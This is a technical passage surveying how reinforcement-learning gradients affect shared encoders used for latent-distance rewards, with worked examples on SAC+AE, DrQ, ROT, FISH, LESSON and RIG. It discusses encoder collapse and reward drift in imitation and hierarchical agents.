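The second row looks like what a collapsed encoder would produce. Nachum and colleagues put a small network in front of both policies and expressed the goals and rewards in its output, and the agent learned almost nothing. But they didn't examine the embeddings, and their description of this variant doesn't specify whether it used a stop-gradient. They offer another explanation, that raw goals give the lower level a usable reward from the first step, before the embedding or the upper level has learned anything. The cosine row also shows that FuN's choices could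 fail on these tasks without a learned encoder. The experiment is evidence of failure with a learned latent reward, but it doesn't identify the cause.

Raw measurements only work if they contain the right quantities. *Sub-policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested HIRO's published code and reports that it performed poorly when the robot had simulated range sensors but not its true position. With camera images, the upper level would have to output entire target images.

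### Encoders with a loss of their own

To handle such inputs, later agents returned to learned goal spaces but trained them with a separate objective. In *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018) call a space learned end to end with the policies "under-defined", meaning that some subtasks may have no goal that expresses them. In their ant tasks, most of the comparison methods, which included an encoder trained by reinforcement learning gradients, made no progress. The paper does not diagnose this failure either.

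The encoder's own objective also trains a second network to predict the future embedding from the current state and the next few actions. It pulls the embeddings of states that actually followed toward the prediction and pushes the embeddings of random stored states away. If the encoder maps every state to the same embedding, the pull and push cancel, and the model picks out the real future state no better than chance. Any encoder that helps distinguish the real future state from a random one has a lower loss.

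They also prove that a low enough loss limits how much return the hierarchy gives up, provided that the lower level's reward includes correction terms. Unlike the guarantee of Gelada and colleagues, this one remains meaningful when the encoder supplies the reward, because it measures lost return in the environment's reward, and a constant encoder fails its condition whenever actions affect where the agent ends up.

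Li, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Subgoal Representations with Slow Dynamics*, use a simpler loss in their agent, LESSON. The lower level earns −‖φ(s_{t+1}) − g‖, where φ is the encoder. To train φ, they first ask for slowness, meaning that consecutive states should have similar embeddings, and point out that φ(s) = 0 for every state satisfies this perfectly. They therefore add a penalty whenever states c steps apart are closer than a margin m:

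‖φ(s_t) − φ(s_{t+1})‖² + max(0, m − ‖φ(s_t) − φ(s_{t+c})‖²)

A constant encoder has a loss of m. If the agent moves steadily in a straight line and c = 10, an encoder that makes each step √m/10 long has a loss of only m/100. The margin also fixes the unit of distance, so the encoder can't raise rewards by shrinking all distances.

LESSON updates φ with this loss alone, which closes the reward, actor and critic paths. The data path stays open, which seems to have helped here. In a task with partly image-based observations, where the ant must push a block aside, the encoder was inaccurate early on but good enough to lead the ant a little further, and the new observations improved the encoder. LESSON reached a 100% success rate in the ant maze after 1.5 million steps, less than half the steps the previous method needed.

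*Balancing Exploration and Exploitation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Latent Landmark Graphs* (2023), another successor, separates the losses less clearly. It replaces the margin with a penalty that grows steeply as the encodings of states c steps apart get closer, and describes the encoder as trained jointly with the policies and value functions of both levels. If "jointly" means that their gradients reach the encoder, the penalty has to keep those encodings apart despite these gradients.

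Once the loss ruled out collapse, the main complaint became drift, the change in reward for unchanged behaviour as the encoder keeps learning. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning*, plotted drift in an ant maze, where the embeddings of a fixed batch of states shifted visibly between 150,000 and 200,000 training steps. Their agent, HESS, keeps LESSON's loss but updates the encoder only at intervals and adds a penalty for moving embeddings, which applies only to those that already fit the loss well.

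*Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a more stable subgoal space than LESSON's or HESS's in a noisy version of the task where the ant must bridge a chasm. Its space did not change significantly between 5 million steps and the end of training. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a 2025 survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, still lists such shifting learning targets among the field's open challenges.

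## Pixel-based actor-critic agents: keeping the policy's gradient out of the shared encoder

The best evidence on how the actor's gradient affects a shared encoder comes from agents that learn to control simulated robots from camera images. The simulator supplies their reward, so they have no goal embedding to corrupt. But their actor and critic share most of an encoder, and researchers have trained such agents both with and without letting the actor's gradient update it.

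*Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (Yarats, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) starts from a large performance gap between two kinds of input. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that also encourages varied actions, scored 974 on a walking task when given the robot's joint positions and speeds, but 33 when given images of the robot. The corresponding scores were 953 and 121 on a reaching task, and 860 and 758 on balancing a pole on a cart.

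The remedy, SAC+AE, gives the actor and the critic the same convolutional layers, but each has its own final layer that outputs the 50-number embedding. The encoder holds over 90% of the agent's weights. Only the critic's prediction loss and an image reconstruction loss update the shared layers. SAC+AE stops the actor's gradient before it reaches them, so the actor's loss trains only the actor's own layers.

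### Which losses should train the encoder?

Yarats and colleagues chose this design after testing the alternatives on six simulated control tasks, with ten runs of each. They report the comparisons as learning curves, without final scores.

| Losses that train the encoder | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction, before control training only | Weaker than versions that kept updating the encoder |
| Reconstruction, repeated after every policy update | Better, but still short of SAC on joint measurements |
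| Reconstruction, critic and actor | Unstable, and worse than reconstruction alone |
| Reconstruction and critic, actor's gradient blocked | Considerably better than with the actor's gradient |

The instability in the third row had two causes. The autoencoder in that version added random noise to every embedding, and performance improved when the researchers reduced the noise. Blocking the actor's gradient improved it further.

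Yarats and colleagues explain the second improvement by noting that the shared encoder is part of the critic, which scores the actor's choices. An actor update that changes the encoder therefore also changes the scoring. They compare this to the moving-target problem that led earlier researchers to give critics a target network.

Blocking the policy's gradient means that less training signal reaches the encoder. To compensate, SAC+AE updates the target copy of the encoder five times as fast as the rest of the target critic (τ = 0.05 against 0.01). SAC+AE also adds a small penalty on the squared length of each embedding. This is harmless when the simulator sets the reward, but it would need rechecking if the reward were a latent distance, because the penalty would then raise the reward by shrinking the embeddings. However, its weight is only one millionth, and the reconstruction loss counteracts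 the shrinking.

Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, kept the rule about the actor's gradient and dropped the reconstruction loss. Their agent, DrQ, shifts each training image by up to four pixels in a random direction and averages the critic's predictions over several shifts. The critic's loss is then the only one that trains the shared layers. After 500,000 steps, the average scores were:

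| Task | SAC+AE | DrQ | SAC on joint measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spin a finger-driven wheel | 914 | 938 | 927 |
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 730 | 868 | 870 |
| Reach a target | 601 | 942 | 975 |
| Run (two-legged "cheetah") | 544 | 660 | 772 |
| Walk | 858 | 921 | 964 |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 810 | 963 | 979 |

Both image-based agents block the actor's gradient, so comparing them doesn't reveal the block's effect. DrQ shows that the critic's gradient alone can train a good encoder when the reward is external, though it also needed the shifted images. Kostrikov and colleagues found that without them, SAC did worse with larger encoders, which they attribute to overfitting.

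### A higher value for the same push

The embedding z appears twice in the actor's loss, −Q(z, π(z)), so by the chain rule the gradient with respect to the encoder's weights φ has two parts:

−(∂Q/∂a · ∂π/∂z + ∂Q/∂z) · ∂z/∂φ

The first part runs through the actor's input and changes the embedding so that the actor will choose a better action, which is a legitimate way to learn. The second part runs through the critic's input, with the action held fixed, and changes the embedding so that the critic gives the same action a higher value.

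A cup on a table shows how the second part behaves when the task is to reach a goal. Suppose the cup is 2 units past its mark, so s − g = 2. The encoder multiplies this gap by w, and the critic has learned to add the push a to the encoded gap, square the result and put a minus sign in front:

Q = −(w(s − g) + a)²

The actor's loss is the squared gap, which starts at 4 because w = 1 and a = 0. Its slope is 4 with respect to a and 8 with respect to w, and the learning rate is 0.05.

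| After one update | Train the action only | Train the action and the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Push a | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Encoder weight w | 1 | 0.6 |
| Squared gap according to the critic | 3.24 | 1.00 |
| True squared gap after the push | 3.24 | 3.24 |

Both agents make the same push and leave the cup 1.8 units from the mark. In the right-hand column, the critic's estimate of the gap drops from 2 to 1. The push accounts for 0.2 of that drop, and the smaller scale accounts for the other 0.8.

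Each further update of this kind halves the estimated gap, provided the critic's own training does not interfere. The values converge to a = −0.4 and w = 0.2, where the estimated gap is zero and the actor's updates stop, although the cup is still 1.6 units from the mark. An agent that trained only the action would continue to a = −2, which puts the cup on the mark.

With equal learning rates, the action accounts for 1/(1 + d²) of the improvement, where d is the initial gap. That share is 80% for a gap of 0.5, 20% for a gap of 2 and about 4% for a gap of 5, so the effect is worst for the goals that most need a change in behaviour. Having goals on both sides of the cup does not help, because the slope with respect to w depends on d² and so has the same sign in both directions. For example, if the actor always pushes the cup halfway to its goal, setting the encoder's w to 0.5 gives those pushes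 a perfect value at every distance.

### What the critic's next update corrects

In SAC+AE and DrQ, the reward comes from the simulator, which limits this error. Suppose that reward is minus the true squared gap, and that we count only the immediate reward. After the update in the right-hand column, the critic predicts −1.00, but the actual reward for the push is −3.24. The prediction is off by 2.24, so the critic's loss pushes w back up.

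Now let the reward be a squared latent distance computed with the same encoder. The cup ends 1.8 units from its mark, which the encoder with w = 0.6 turns into 1.08, so the reward is −1.17. The critic's prediction is off by only 0.17. A shrunken encoder has produced the inflated value and has also produced most of the evidence that would confirm it. (If the program computed the reward before the update and stored it, the critic would still be trained toward −3.24. Stored rewards can delay the problem in this way until the program recomputes them or collects new ones.)

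The experiments by Yarats and colleagues are evidence that the actor's gradient does harm, but not that it collapses a reward encoder, because their reward never depended on the encoder. With an outside reward, one would expect the actor's and critic's losses to change the shared layers in conflicting ways, which is consistent with the unstable training. Agents that also take their reward from the shared encoder would lose part of the correction that an outside reward provides. Some imitation agents built on DrQ-v2, a successor to DrQ, compute their rewards with its encoder.

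### Freezing the critic's side

Agents with memory had the same problem. An earlier, widely used code base for them gave the actor and the critic separate recurrent encoders because sharing one had made the gradients unstable. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) examined that code in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* and concluded that the instability came mainly from a bias in the actor's loss.

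To isolate the bias, they wrote out the gradients for two separate encoders and for one shared encoder, then subtracted. The shared case has two extra terms. The first is the gradient through the critic's input, derived above. The second is the gradient of the actor's loss with respect to the critic's weights, which appears when the program trains everything on the sum of the actor and critic losses. The second term is cruder because it raises the critic's predictions directly, without any change to the encoder.

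Both terms vanish if the actor's loss uses frozen copies of the critic and of the encoder that feeds it:

−Q̄(ē(s), π(e(s)))

The bars mark the frozen parts, and s stands for the whole history of observations and actions, which the encoder condenses. This rule is looser than the one in SAC+AE and DrQ, because the actor's loss can still train the encoder through the actor's input. Ni and colleagues also tried the stricter rule in preliminary tests on simulated robots with either positions or velocities hidden, and saw negligible differences in performance.

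Their test compares two ways of freezing, so it does not measure how much freezing helps. SAC+AE measures a gain, but from removing both parts of the actor's gradient at once. Together, the results are consistent with the actor's gradient doing harm through the critic's input, but also with other explanations, since one set of tests used camera images and the other used low-dimensional measurements.

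The choice between the two rules could matter more with a latent-distance reward. Under the looser rule, the actor's loss has no gradient that directly favours a higher value for the same action, but it can still change the shared encoder. If the reward uses the current encoder, the same push can earn a different reward after each actor update. The stricter rule stops actor updates from changing the reward, although the critic's loss can still change it.

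### When the policy's gradient keeps goals apart

Letting the policy's gradient into the shared encoder can work better for agents that learn to reach goals using only a fixed set of recordings.

*HIQL* (Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) uses such recordings to train a value function V(s, φ(g)), with φ as the goal encoder. A high-level policy then predicts the encoding of a waypoint some steps ahead, and a low-level policy picks an action to reach it. The reward r(s, g) depends on the state and the goal themselves, and in the paper's one-dimensional example it is 0 at the goal and −1 everywhere else. So changing φ can make the value function or the policies worse, but it can't raise the reward.

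*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of HIQL whose encoder takes both the state and the goal and is trained only by the value loss. The encoder is then frozen before either policy uses it. This separates the encoder from the policy more than SAC+AE does, and Hyeon and colleagues find that the encoder can discard information the low-level policy needs.

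They illustrate the problem on a number line where the agent can step left or right. The value of a state depends only on its distance from the goal, so an encoder that outputs |s − g| is enough to predict every value exactly. But its output is the same whether the goal is one step to the left or one step to the right, so a policy that reads this output can't determine which way to go. The encoder has merged the two goals even though the value function is perfect and nobody has tampered with the reward.

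To test this on harder tasks, they used the cube-moving tasks from *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025). They trained one low-level policy on HIQL's frozen encoding and another jointly with its own goal encoder, using the policy's loss for both. At test time an oracle gave each policy the correct waypoints, which ruled out mistakes by the high-level policy. The policy with its own encoder succeeded much more often. The value function's values rose toward the goal along most of each optimal path, so the value function did not cause the difference.

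Hyeon and colleagues call an encoding Z action-sufficient if I(A; G | S, Z) = 0, meaning that once you know the state S and the encoding Z, also knowing the goal G doesn't help you predict the best action A. They prove that the policy's average error is the sum of a modelling error, which training can reduce, and I(A; G | S, Z), which policy training cannot remove while the encoder stays fixed.

Yarats and colleagues had argued almost the opposite, that the critic's gradient gives the encoder everything the policy needs. The two claims are compatible because SAC's critic predicts the value of a particular action, while HIQL's value function does not take an action as input. On the number line, a step right has a higher value if the goal is to the right than if it is to the left, so SAC's critic has to distinguish the two goals. HIQL's value function can merge them.

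The policy losses differ too. HIQL's policies maximise

exp(β · advantage) · log π(a | s, φ)

where a is the action in the recording, β is a constant and the advantage measures how much that action improved the value. The value function enters only through the weight in front. If the program treats this weight as a number, the encoder can't lower the loss by making a state look more valuable. It has to help predict the recorded action. Suppose that half the goals call for a step left and half for a step right, with equal weights. An encoder that merges them leaves the policy guessing, at a loss of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) per example. An encoder that separates them can bring the loss close to zero.

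So "block the actor's gradient" is too broad a rule, because the gradient's effect on the encoder depends on the actor's loss. The gradient of −Q through the critic's input pushes the encoder toward embeddings with high predicted value, whereas an action-prediction loss trains it to distinguish observations that call for different actions.

Even the second kind would not protect a latent-distance reward. On the number line, the sign of g − s is enough to choose every action, but it carries no information about distance. An encoder can also halve all its outputs without affecting action prediction, because the policy's next layer can double its weights. The loss separates goals that need different actions, but it does not determine how far apart they are.

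### Training the encoder on neither loss

Some recent agents keep both the actor's and the critic's losses out of the encoder. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) does this in MR.Q, which handles both images and direct measurements. Using the same settings in 118 environments from four benchmarks, MR.Q was competitive with both specialised and general-purpose agents. The iQRL agent of Scannell and colleagues separates its losses similarly.

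MR.Q's encoder learns to predict the reward, the next embedding and whether the episode will end. The value function and the policy take the embeddings as input but train separately, so neither the critic's nor the actor's gradients reach the encoder. One reason Fujimoto and colleagues give for this design is that the targets for value and policy learning keep changing during training, while the environment's rewards and dynamics provide a steadier signal.

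MR.Q's implementation also removes a less obvious link between the policy and the encoder. In the theory behind MR.Q, the encoder predicts a joint embedding of the next state and the action the policy would take there. Every change in the policy then changes what the encoder has to predict, even though no gradient passes between them. The implementation predicts the embedding of the next state alone, though the policy still affects the encoder through the data it collects.

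The encoder can still collapse for reasons unrelated to the policy. Fujimoto and colleagues warn of trivial solutions when the data cover too little of the environment or the reward is sparse. They use a target network for the next embedding to reduce this risk.

MR.Q also updates its encoder in bursts and leaves it unchanged in between, so that the value function and the policy have fixed inputs. A latent-distance reward computed with that encoder would also stay fixed between bursts, but the reward for every stored step could change at once after each burst.

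## Imitation by optimal transport: rewards from a slow copy of the agent's encoder

Some imitation agents learn to control a robot from camera images, as SAC+AE and DrQ do, but get no reward from a simulator. Instead, they embed their own video and a recording of an expert with the encoder that reinforcement learning is training, and compute the reward by comparing the embeddings. The encoder is therefore trained on a reward that depends on its own output.

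Cohen, Amos and colleagues (2021), in *Imitation Learning from Pixel Observations for Continuous Control*, developed recipes for learning from recordings that show what the expert saw but not the expert's actions. Their agents reached expert-level performance on the simulated robots of the DeepMind Control suite. Haldar, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *Watch and Match*, built on this work in an agent called ROT (Regularized Optimal Transport), which also uses the expert's actions. They warn that when the encoder's weights change, the rewards change too, and training becomes unstable. They therefore compute the rewards with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, a method they took from Cohen and colleagues.

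### Matching two videos

Optimal transport is a method for turning one collection into another with the least work. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to reshaping one pile of sand into another, where the work depends on how much sand moves and how far. In imitation, the two collections are the frames of the robot's video and the frames of the expert's.

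Suppose each video has T frames, and let C(t, t′) be the cost of matching the robot's frame t with the expert's frame t′. ROT uses 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. A transport plan μ assigns a weight to every pair of frames. Each frame of either video has a total weight of 1/T to give out. The best plan, μ*, has the lowest total cost, and the robot's reward for frame t is its share of that cost with a minus sign:

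r_t = −Σ C(t, t′) μ*(t, t′), summed over t′ = 1 to T

In a small example, each video has two frames, and each frame's embedding is (1, x). The 1 represents the table and walls, which never change, and x is the cup's progress toward its mark. The expert's frames are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the robot's first frame is also (1, 0). We only need to compare two transport plans, matching the frames in order or in reverse, because any other plan is a mixture of these.

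| Robot's second frame | Cost in order | Cost in reverse | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup not moved, x = 0 | 0.146 | 0.146 | −0.146 |
| Cup halfway, x = 0.5 | 0.026 | 0.199 | −0.026 |
| Cup on its mark, x = 1 | 0 | 0.293 | 0 |

A robot that leaves the cup alone can't match both of its frames to the expert's first one, because each expert frame carries only half of the total weight. It has to match one frame to the expert's frame of the finished job, and the distance between the two lowers its reward. Real videos have hundreds of frames, so agents usually find an approximate plan with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which is faster and spreads each frame's weight over several matches.

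The plan ignores the order of the frames, so a robot that began with the cup on its mark and pushed it back to the start would also get a total reward of 0. Zhu and colleagues call this a "bag of states" and warn that it discards information about time. *See to Touch* (2023) points out that ignoring order can also help. A robot that repeats the expert's first frame and then does everything one step late loses only a little reward, because neighbouring frames match well.

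The matching rule constrains the pairs but not their costs, so it does not prevent collapse. If training shrank the encoder's second number to a tenth of its value, the reward for the robot that leaves the cup alone would rise from −0.146 to −0.0025. If the second number shrank to zero, every pair would have zero cost and every video would receive the full reward. The unchanging background gives the embeddings a common direction to collapse onto.

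### What trains ROT's encoder

ROT starts with behaviour cloning, which trains the encoder and the actor to reproduce the expert's actions from the recorded images. The agent then practises with the transport reward, using an algorithm based on DrQ-v2 and a randomly initialised critic. To compute the reward, ROT passes each image through DrQ-v2's convolutional encoder and one further layer.

Haldar and colleagues do not specify which losses train the encoder during practice. If ROT keeps DrQ's rule, only the critic's loss trains it. The critic's loss can then change the transport rewards in its own targets, because those rewards are computed with a slow copy of the same encoder.

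The actor has a second source of guidance. Its loss is a weighted sum of −Q and the squared difference between its actions and the expert's:

(1 − λ) · (−Q) + αλ · (squared difference)

Here α is fixed at 0.03, and λ is the fraction of stored states in which the critic scores the action of the original cloned policy, kept frozen, above the actor's. Early in training, this pulls the actor back toward the cloned policy when an untrained critic would push it toward worse actions.

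The expert term would not help after a collapse. If every reward were equal and the critic therefore scored all actions the same, it would never score the cloned policy's action higher, so λ would be 0 and the expert term would be switched off. A flat Q would give the actor no gradient either, so the policy would stop improving even though the expert's actions were still available.

### Two descriptions of the same copy

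The main text of *Watch and Match* describes the reward encoder as a copy updated by Polyak averaging, which blends in a small fraction τ of the new weights at each update. The appendix instead describes a copy that takes the encoder's current weights at fixed intervals, listed in the settings as 20,000 steps.

These would behave very differently. The settings don't include a τ for the encoder, but the critic's is 0.01. At that rate, the copy would lag the trained encoder by about 100 updates, or 200 steps if the agent updates every second step. A copy refreshed every 20,000 steps would lag by 10,000 steps on average, fifty times as far.

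The difference matters most for the robot experiments. Haldar and colleagues tested ROT on 14 tasks with a real robot arm, such as hanging a mug and pouring almonds from one cup into another. Each task had one demonstration and an hour of practice, or about 6,000 steps. If the 20,000-step interval applied, the copy never changed, and the rewards would have come from the cloned encoder throughout while the policy's encoder kept learning. With Polyak averaging, the reward encoder would have followed the trained one closely.

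ROT succeeded in 90.1% of the robot trials, compared with 36.1% for behaviour cloning alone and 14.6% for an agent with an adversarial reward, which comes from a network trained to tell the agent from the expert. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the copy, because cloning uses no reward and the adversarial agent uses a different kind. In simulation, *Watch and Match* also tests removing the pretraining, removing the pull toward the expert's actions and changing how λ is set, but it contains no run with rewards computed from the live encoder. Its statement that the copy is "necessary" to keep rewards steady therefore explains a precaution whose effect was not measured.

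### What a stored reward already prevents

ROT computes rewards at the end of each episode and stores them in the replay buffer as plain numbers, so gradients could not reach the encoder through the reward even if the program used the live encoder instead of a slow copy. The copy would be needed to block those gradients only if the program recomputed the reward inside a loss and let gradients flow through it.

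ROT, then, uses the copy to make the rewards change less often. The buffer holds 150,000 steps, and an episode in Meta-World, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, lasts 125 steps in most of ROT's tests. A full buffer could therefore contain rewards from about 1,200 versions of the live encoder, one for each episode, but from only eight or nine versions of a copy refreshed every 20,000 steps (assuming one stored step per environment step).

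Rewards from eight versions of the copy can still conflict. If a refresh changes the reward for an unmoved cup from −0.15 to −0.10, the buffer contains both values for the same behaviour. The critic minimises its squared error by predicting a value between them, and its prediction drifts toward −0.10 as new episodes replace the old ones. A slow copy makes these conflicts rarer, though each one may be larger because the encoder has had longer to change.

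### The same end point, reached in jumps

A slow copy of the encoder can't stop changes that come through the critic path, because each refresh brings them into the reward. The two-weight example from the earlier analysis shows how far these changes can go. In that example, the encoder multiplied the cup's distance x by w, the reward was −wx, and the critic predicted −vwx.

Now a copy of the encoder with weight w̄ supplies the reward, −w̄x. Both w and w̄ start at 1. We hold w̄ fixed until the critic's predictions are exact, which happens when vw = w̄, then set w̄ to the new w and repeat. With small, equal learning rates, w² − v² stays constant as before, so each value of w determines the next.

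| Critic weight v at the start | w at 1st refresh | w at 5th refresh | w in the long run | Long-run w without a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.27 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 1.2 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |

The copy doesn't change the end point. In the last row, the encoder still collapses, but w is 0.74 at the first refresh and 0.18 at the tenth, instead of falling continuously to zero. If training ended before the first refresh, the reward would never change, which may be what happened on ROT's robot.

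(This example uses plain distance. For ROT's cosine cost, w would have to stand for the size of the cup's coordinate relative to the background, and real critics predict many steps ahead, so the numbers don't carry over.)

The delay helps somewhat. Until the next refresh, the critic has to predict rewards that the encoder can't influence, as if they came from a simulator, which makes the encoder less likely to merge a near cup with a far one. But the delay protects only distinctions that the copy can still make. If the encoder loses a detail that matters little for the current rewards and the program then refreshes the copy, later rewards no longer depend on that detail, so the critic can predict them without recovering it.

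A program could also check each scheduled refresh before accepting it, though ROT does not. It would score the same set of old videos with the current copy and its proposed replacement, and keep the current copy if the replacement narrowed the gap between the scores of good and bad videos.

### Learning through dozens of refreshes

ROT's simulated runs were long enough for refreshes to matter. The DeepMind Control tasks allowed 2 million steps, enough for 100 refreshes at the interval given in the appendix. Haldar and colleagues report how many steps ROT and the best competing method each took to reach 90% of the expert's performance.

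On five of the ten DeepMind Control tasks, that competitor was an agent with the transport reward alone. It had no cloned encoder to start from and no pull toward the expert's actions, so the latent reward was its only guide. (The team calls it Sinkhorn Imitation Learning, but its settings include the same 20,000-step copy as ROT's.) This transport-only agent reached 90% on four of the five tasks. Dividing the steps by 20,000 gives the refreshes each agent went through:

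| Task | ROT: steps | ROT: refreshes | Transport reward only: steps | Transport reward only: refreshes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a two-link pendulum | 200,000 | 10 | 600,000 | 30 |
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 100,000 | 5 | 350,000 | 17 |
| Spin a finger-driven wheel | 20,000 | 1 | 700,000 | 35 |
| Stand on one leg ("hopper") | 60,000 | 3 | 750,000 | 37 |

These results suggest that a latent reward from a shared encoder need not soon collapse. A collapsed encoder would have rewarded all videos equally, so the transport-only agent could not have learned to imitate the expert from it. That agent's first rewards presumably came from an untrained copy of the encoder too, which makes its success more striking.

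The runs don't show that the copy prevented a collapse, since the live encoder might have worked as well. On the fifth task, making a two-legged robot run, the transport-only agent did not reach 90% within 2 million steps. Slow exploration, moving rewards or a partial collapse could explain this, but *Watch and Match* doesn't report the embedding measurements needed to tell which.

### FISH freezes the encoder and tests the alternative

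A year later, the same research group published a robot learning method that keeps its reward encoder fixed, and compared it with a version whose encoder could change. Of these imitation papers, this one comes closest to comparing training with and without reinforcement learning gradients reaching the encoder.

*Teach a Robot to FISH* (Haldar, Pari and colleagues, 2023) starts from less than a minute of demonstrations. Its agent, FISH, has a fixed base policy that roughly copies the demonstration. A second policy, trained by reinforcement learning on transport rewards, adds small corrections. The encoder learns by behaviour cloning on the demonstrations and is then frozen. The stated reason for freezing it is the same as for ROT's slow copy. The published reward formula omits the minus sign, which *See to Touch* includes when describing the same method.

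The comparison covers two tasks, flipping a bagel with a gripper and picking up a dollar bill with a four-fingered hand. Success rates are over ten trials:

| Version | Bagel | Dollar bill |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Encoder allowed to change | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Frozen encoder, but the correction policy does not see the base policy's action | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Haldar and colleagues conclude that both the frozen encoder and the view of the base action are necessary. The evidence for the frozen encoder comes only from the dollar bill task, since unfreezing made no difference on the bagel task. The drop from eight successes to none is too large to attribute to chance across ten trials. But the trials don't measure how much results vary between training runs, and a single bad run could also produce a zero.

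Even if the effect is real, it could have several causes. The encoder feeds the correction policy and its critic as well as the reward, so unfreezing it changes their inputs too. The base policy does not explain the effect, because for the hand it replays the recorded actions regardless of the encoder. On its own, it picked up the bill in two of ten trials, so training with the unfrozen encoder seems to have produced corrections that made the robot perform worse than it did with none.

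The FISH paper reports neither the latent reward during these runs nor the spread of the embeddings. A reward that rose while the robot kept dropping the bill would suggest collapse, while one that fluctuated would make drift more likely. The encoder may also have lost the features it learned from the demonstration, as pretrained networks can when they start receiving gradients from a new critic. It is also unclear which loss trained the unfrozen encoder, so the result can't be attributed specifically to gradients from the critic or the actor.

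A run with two encoders, one frozen for the reward and one trainable for the policy, would distinguish the first two explanations from a problem with the policy's inputs. ROT's robot runs may have used this setup, if the encoder copy was never refreshed. Their high success rate suggests that a changing input to the policy doesn't by itself make training fail, but the tasks were different, and ROT has no base policy to correct.

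In the FISH paper's comparison over nine tasks, FISH succeeded in 93% of trials and ROT in 24%. FISH's frozen encoder probably explains little of this gap. The robots practised for at most 20 minutes, which is about 2,000 steps at the pace of ROT's own robot runs, so a copy of the encoder refreshed every 20,000 steps would have stayed frozen in ROT too. Haldar and colleagues attribute the gap to FISH's fixed base policy, which reinforcement learning can't damage.

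When the team replaced the cloned encoder with frozen ones pretrained on large image or video collections, success ranged from 0 to 0.3 on the bagel task and from 0 to 0.1 on the dollar bill task. The frozen encoders could not collapse under reinforcement learning, but they apparently did not represent what mattered for these two tasks.

### Giving the reward encoder a different job

Designers who want the reward encoder to keep learning can give it an objective that a constant embedding would not satisfy. *Imitation learning with Sinkhorn Distances* (Papagiannis and Li, 2020) uses a cosine cost in an "adversarially learned feature space". In adversarial training, one network learns to make the agent's behaviour look unlike the expert's, while the agent learns to reduce the difference.

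This reverses the pressure on the encoder. In the two-frame example, the objective used to train the cost improves when the unmoved cup's cost rises, so training enlarges the cup's coordinate instead of shrinking it. A constant encoder would give a cost of zero, the worst value for that objective. Since cosine cost can't exceed 2, the encoder also can't lower rewards without limit by stretching distances.

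Adversarial training has a different weakness. If the expert's video was recorded in the morning and the robot practises in the afternoon, the encoder can raise the cost by emphasising the light on the wall, which the robot can't change. The reward also keeps changing in response to the agent. For this reason, ROT uses transport instead of an adversarial reward, and its agent usually learned faster. The exception was a simulated pushing task, where the adversarial agent reached 90% of the expert's performance in 600,000 steps and ROT took 1.1 million.

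An encoder can also learn from the robot's actions. *Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Inverse Dynamics Representations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) addresses imitation when the agent's surroundings differ slightly from the expert's. An inverse dynamics model takes two successive observations and predicts the action that led from one to the other. Training an encoder this way does little to make it represent details such as the light on the wall, which don't help to identify the action. A constant encoder would do badly, because the model would receive the same input whatever the action was.

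The loss prevents the encoder from collapsing completely, but the encoder may still discard information that the reward needs. If the camera shows the robot's arm clearly, the arm's motion is enough to identify nearly every action, so the encoder can ignore the cup. The transport reward would then favour a robot that moves its arm as the expert did, whether or not it also moves the cup.

Language models have begun to learn from expert demonstrations in a similar way, without a latent distance. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a model to reason from expert answers alone, using a critic in place of a program that checks answers. The critic is "relativistic", meaning that it judges each answer relative to another. On Countdown, a controlled arithmetic task, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning with checked answers. It clearly beat the alternatives on poetry writing, which has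 no checker.

If the policy and the critic in such a system share weights, training the policy can change the critic's judgments even though no gradient passes through them. Similarly, training a shared encoder can change a stored latent-distance reward the next time the program computes it. *Escaping the Verifier* attributes its stable training to its formulation and its relativistic critic, but leaves adversarial set-ups that stay stable across a wider range of domains to future work.

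## RIG and its successors: training the encoder apart from the policy

In RIG (reinforcement learning with imagined goals), a robot-learning method by Nair and colleagues, neither the policy nor the critic trains the encoder. The encoder learns only to compress camera images so that a second network can rebuild them, and the policy's reward is latent distance in the resulting space. The target images stay the same whatever the encoder's weights are, whereas in ROT, changing the encoder also changes the rewards that the critic has to predict.

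RIG works as follows:

1. An arm moves at random in front of a camera. In simulation, simple reaching took 100 images and the other tasks 10,000.
2. A variational autoencoder (VAE), made of an encoder and a decoder, learns to reconstruct these images.
3. RIG fits a bell-shaped distribution to their embeddings.
4. For each practice episode, the program draws a random vector from this distribution to serve as the goal embedding. There is no goal image, which is why the goals are "imagined".
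5. The policy tries to reach the goal. The program stores the image before each action, the action, the image after it and the goal vector.
6. To train the policy and the critic, the program picks a stored step, encodes its images with the current encoder and computes −‖z′ − z_g‖. Half the time, it first replaces the stored goal with a new random one.
7. Every few episodes, the VAE trains further on a mixture of the original images and newer ones.

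After training, a user supplies a real goal image, and the encoder turns it into the goal embedding.

### When the reward changes

For each image, the VAE's encoder outputs a mean and a spread for every coordinate of the embedding. The decoder rebuilds the image from a random draw within that spread. The loss is

reconstruction error + β · KL

where KL measures how far the distribution for this image lies from a standard bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. RIG uses β = 5 and computes the reward from the means.

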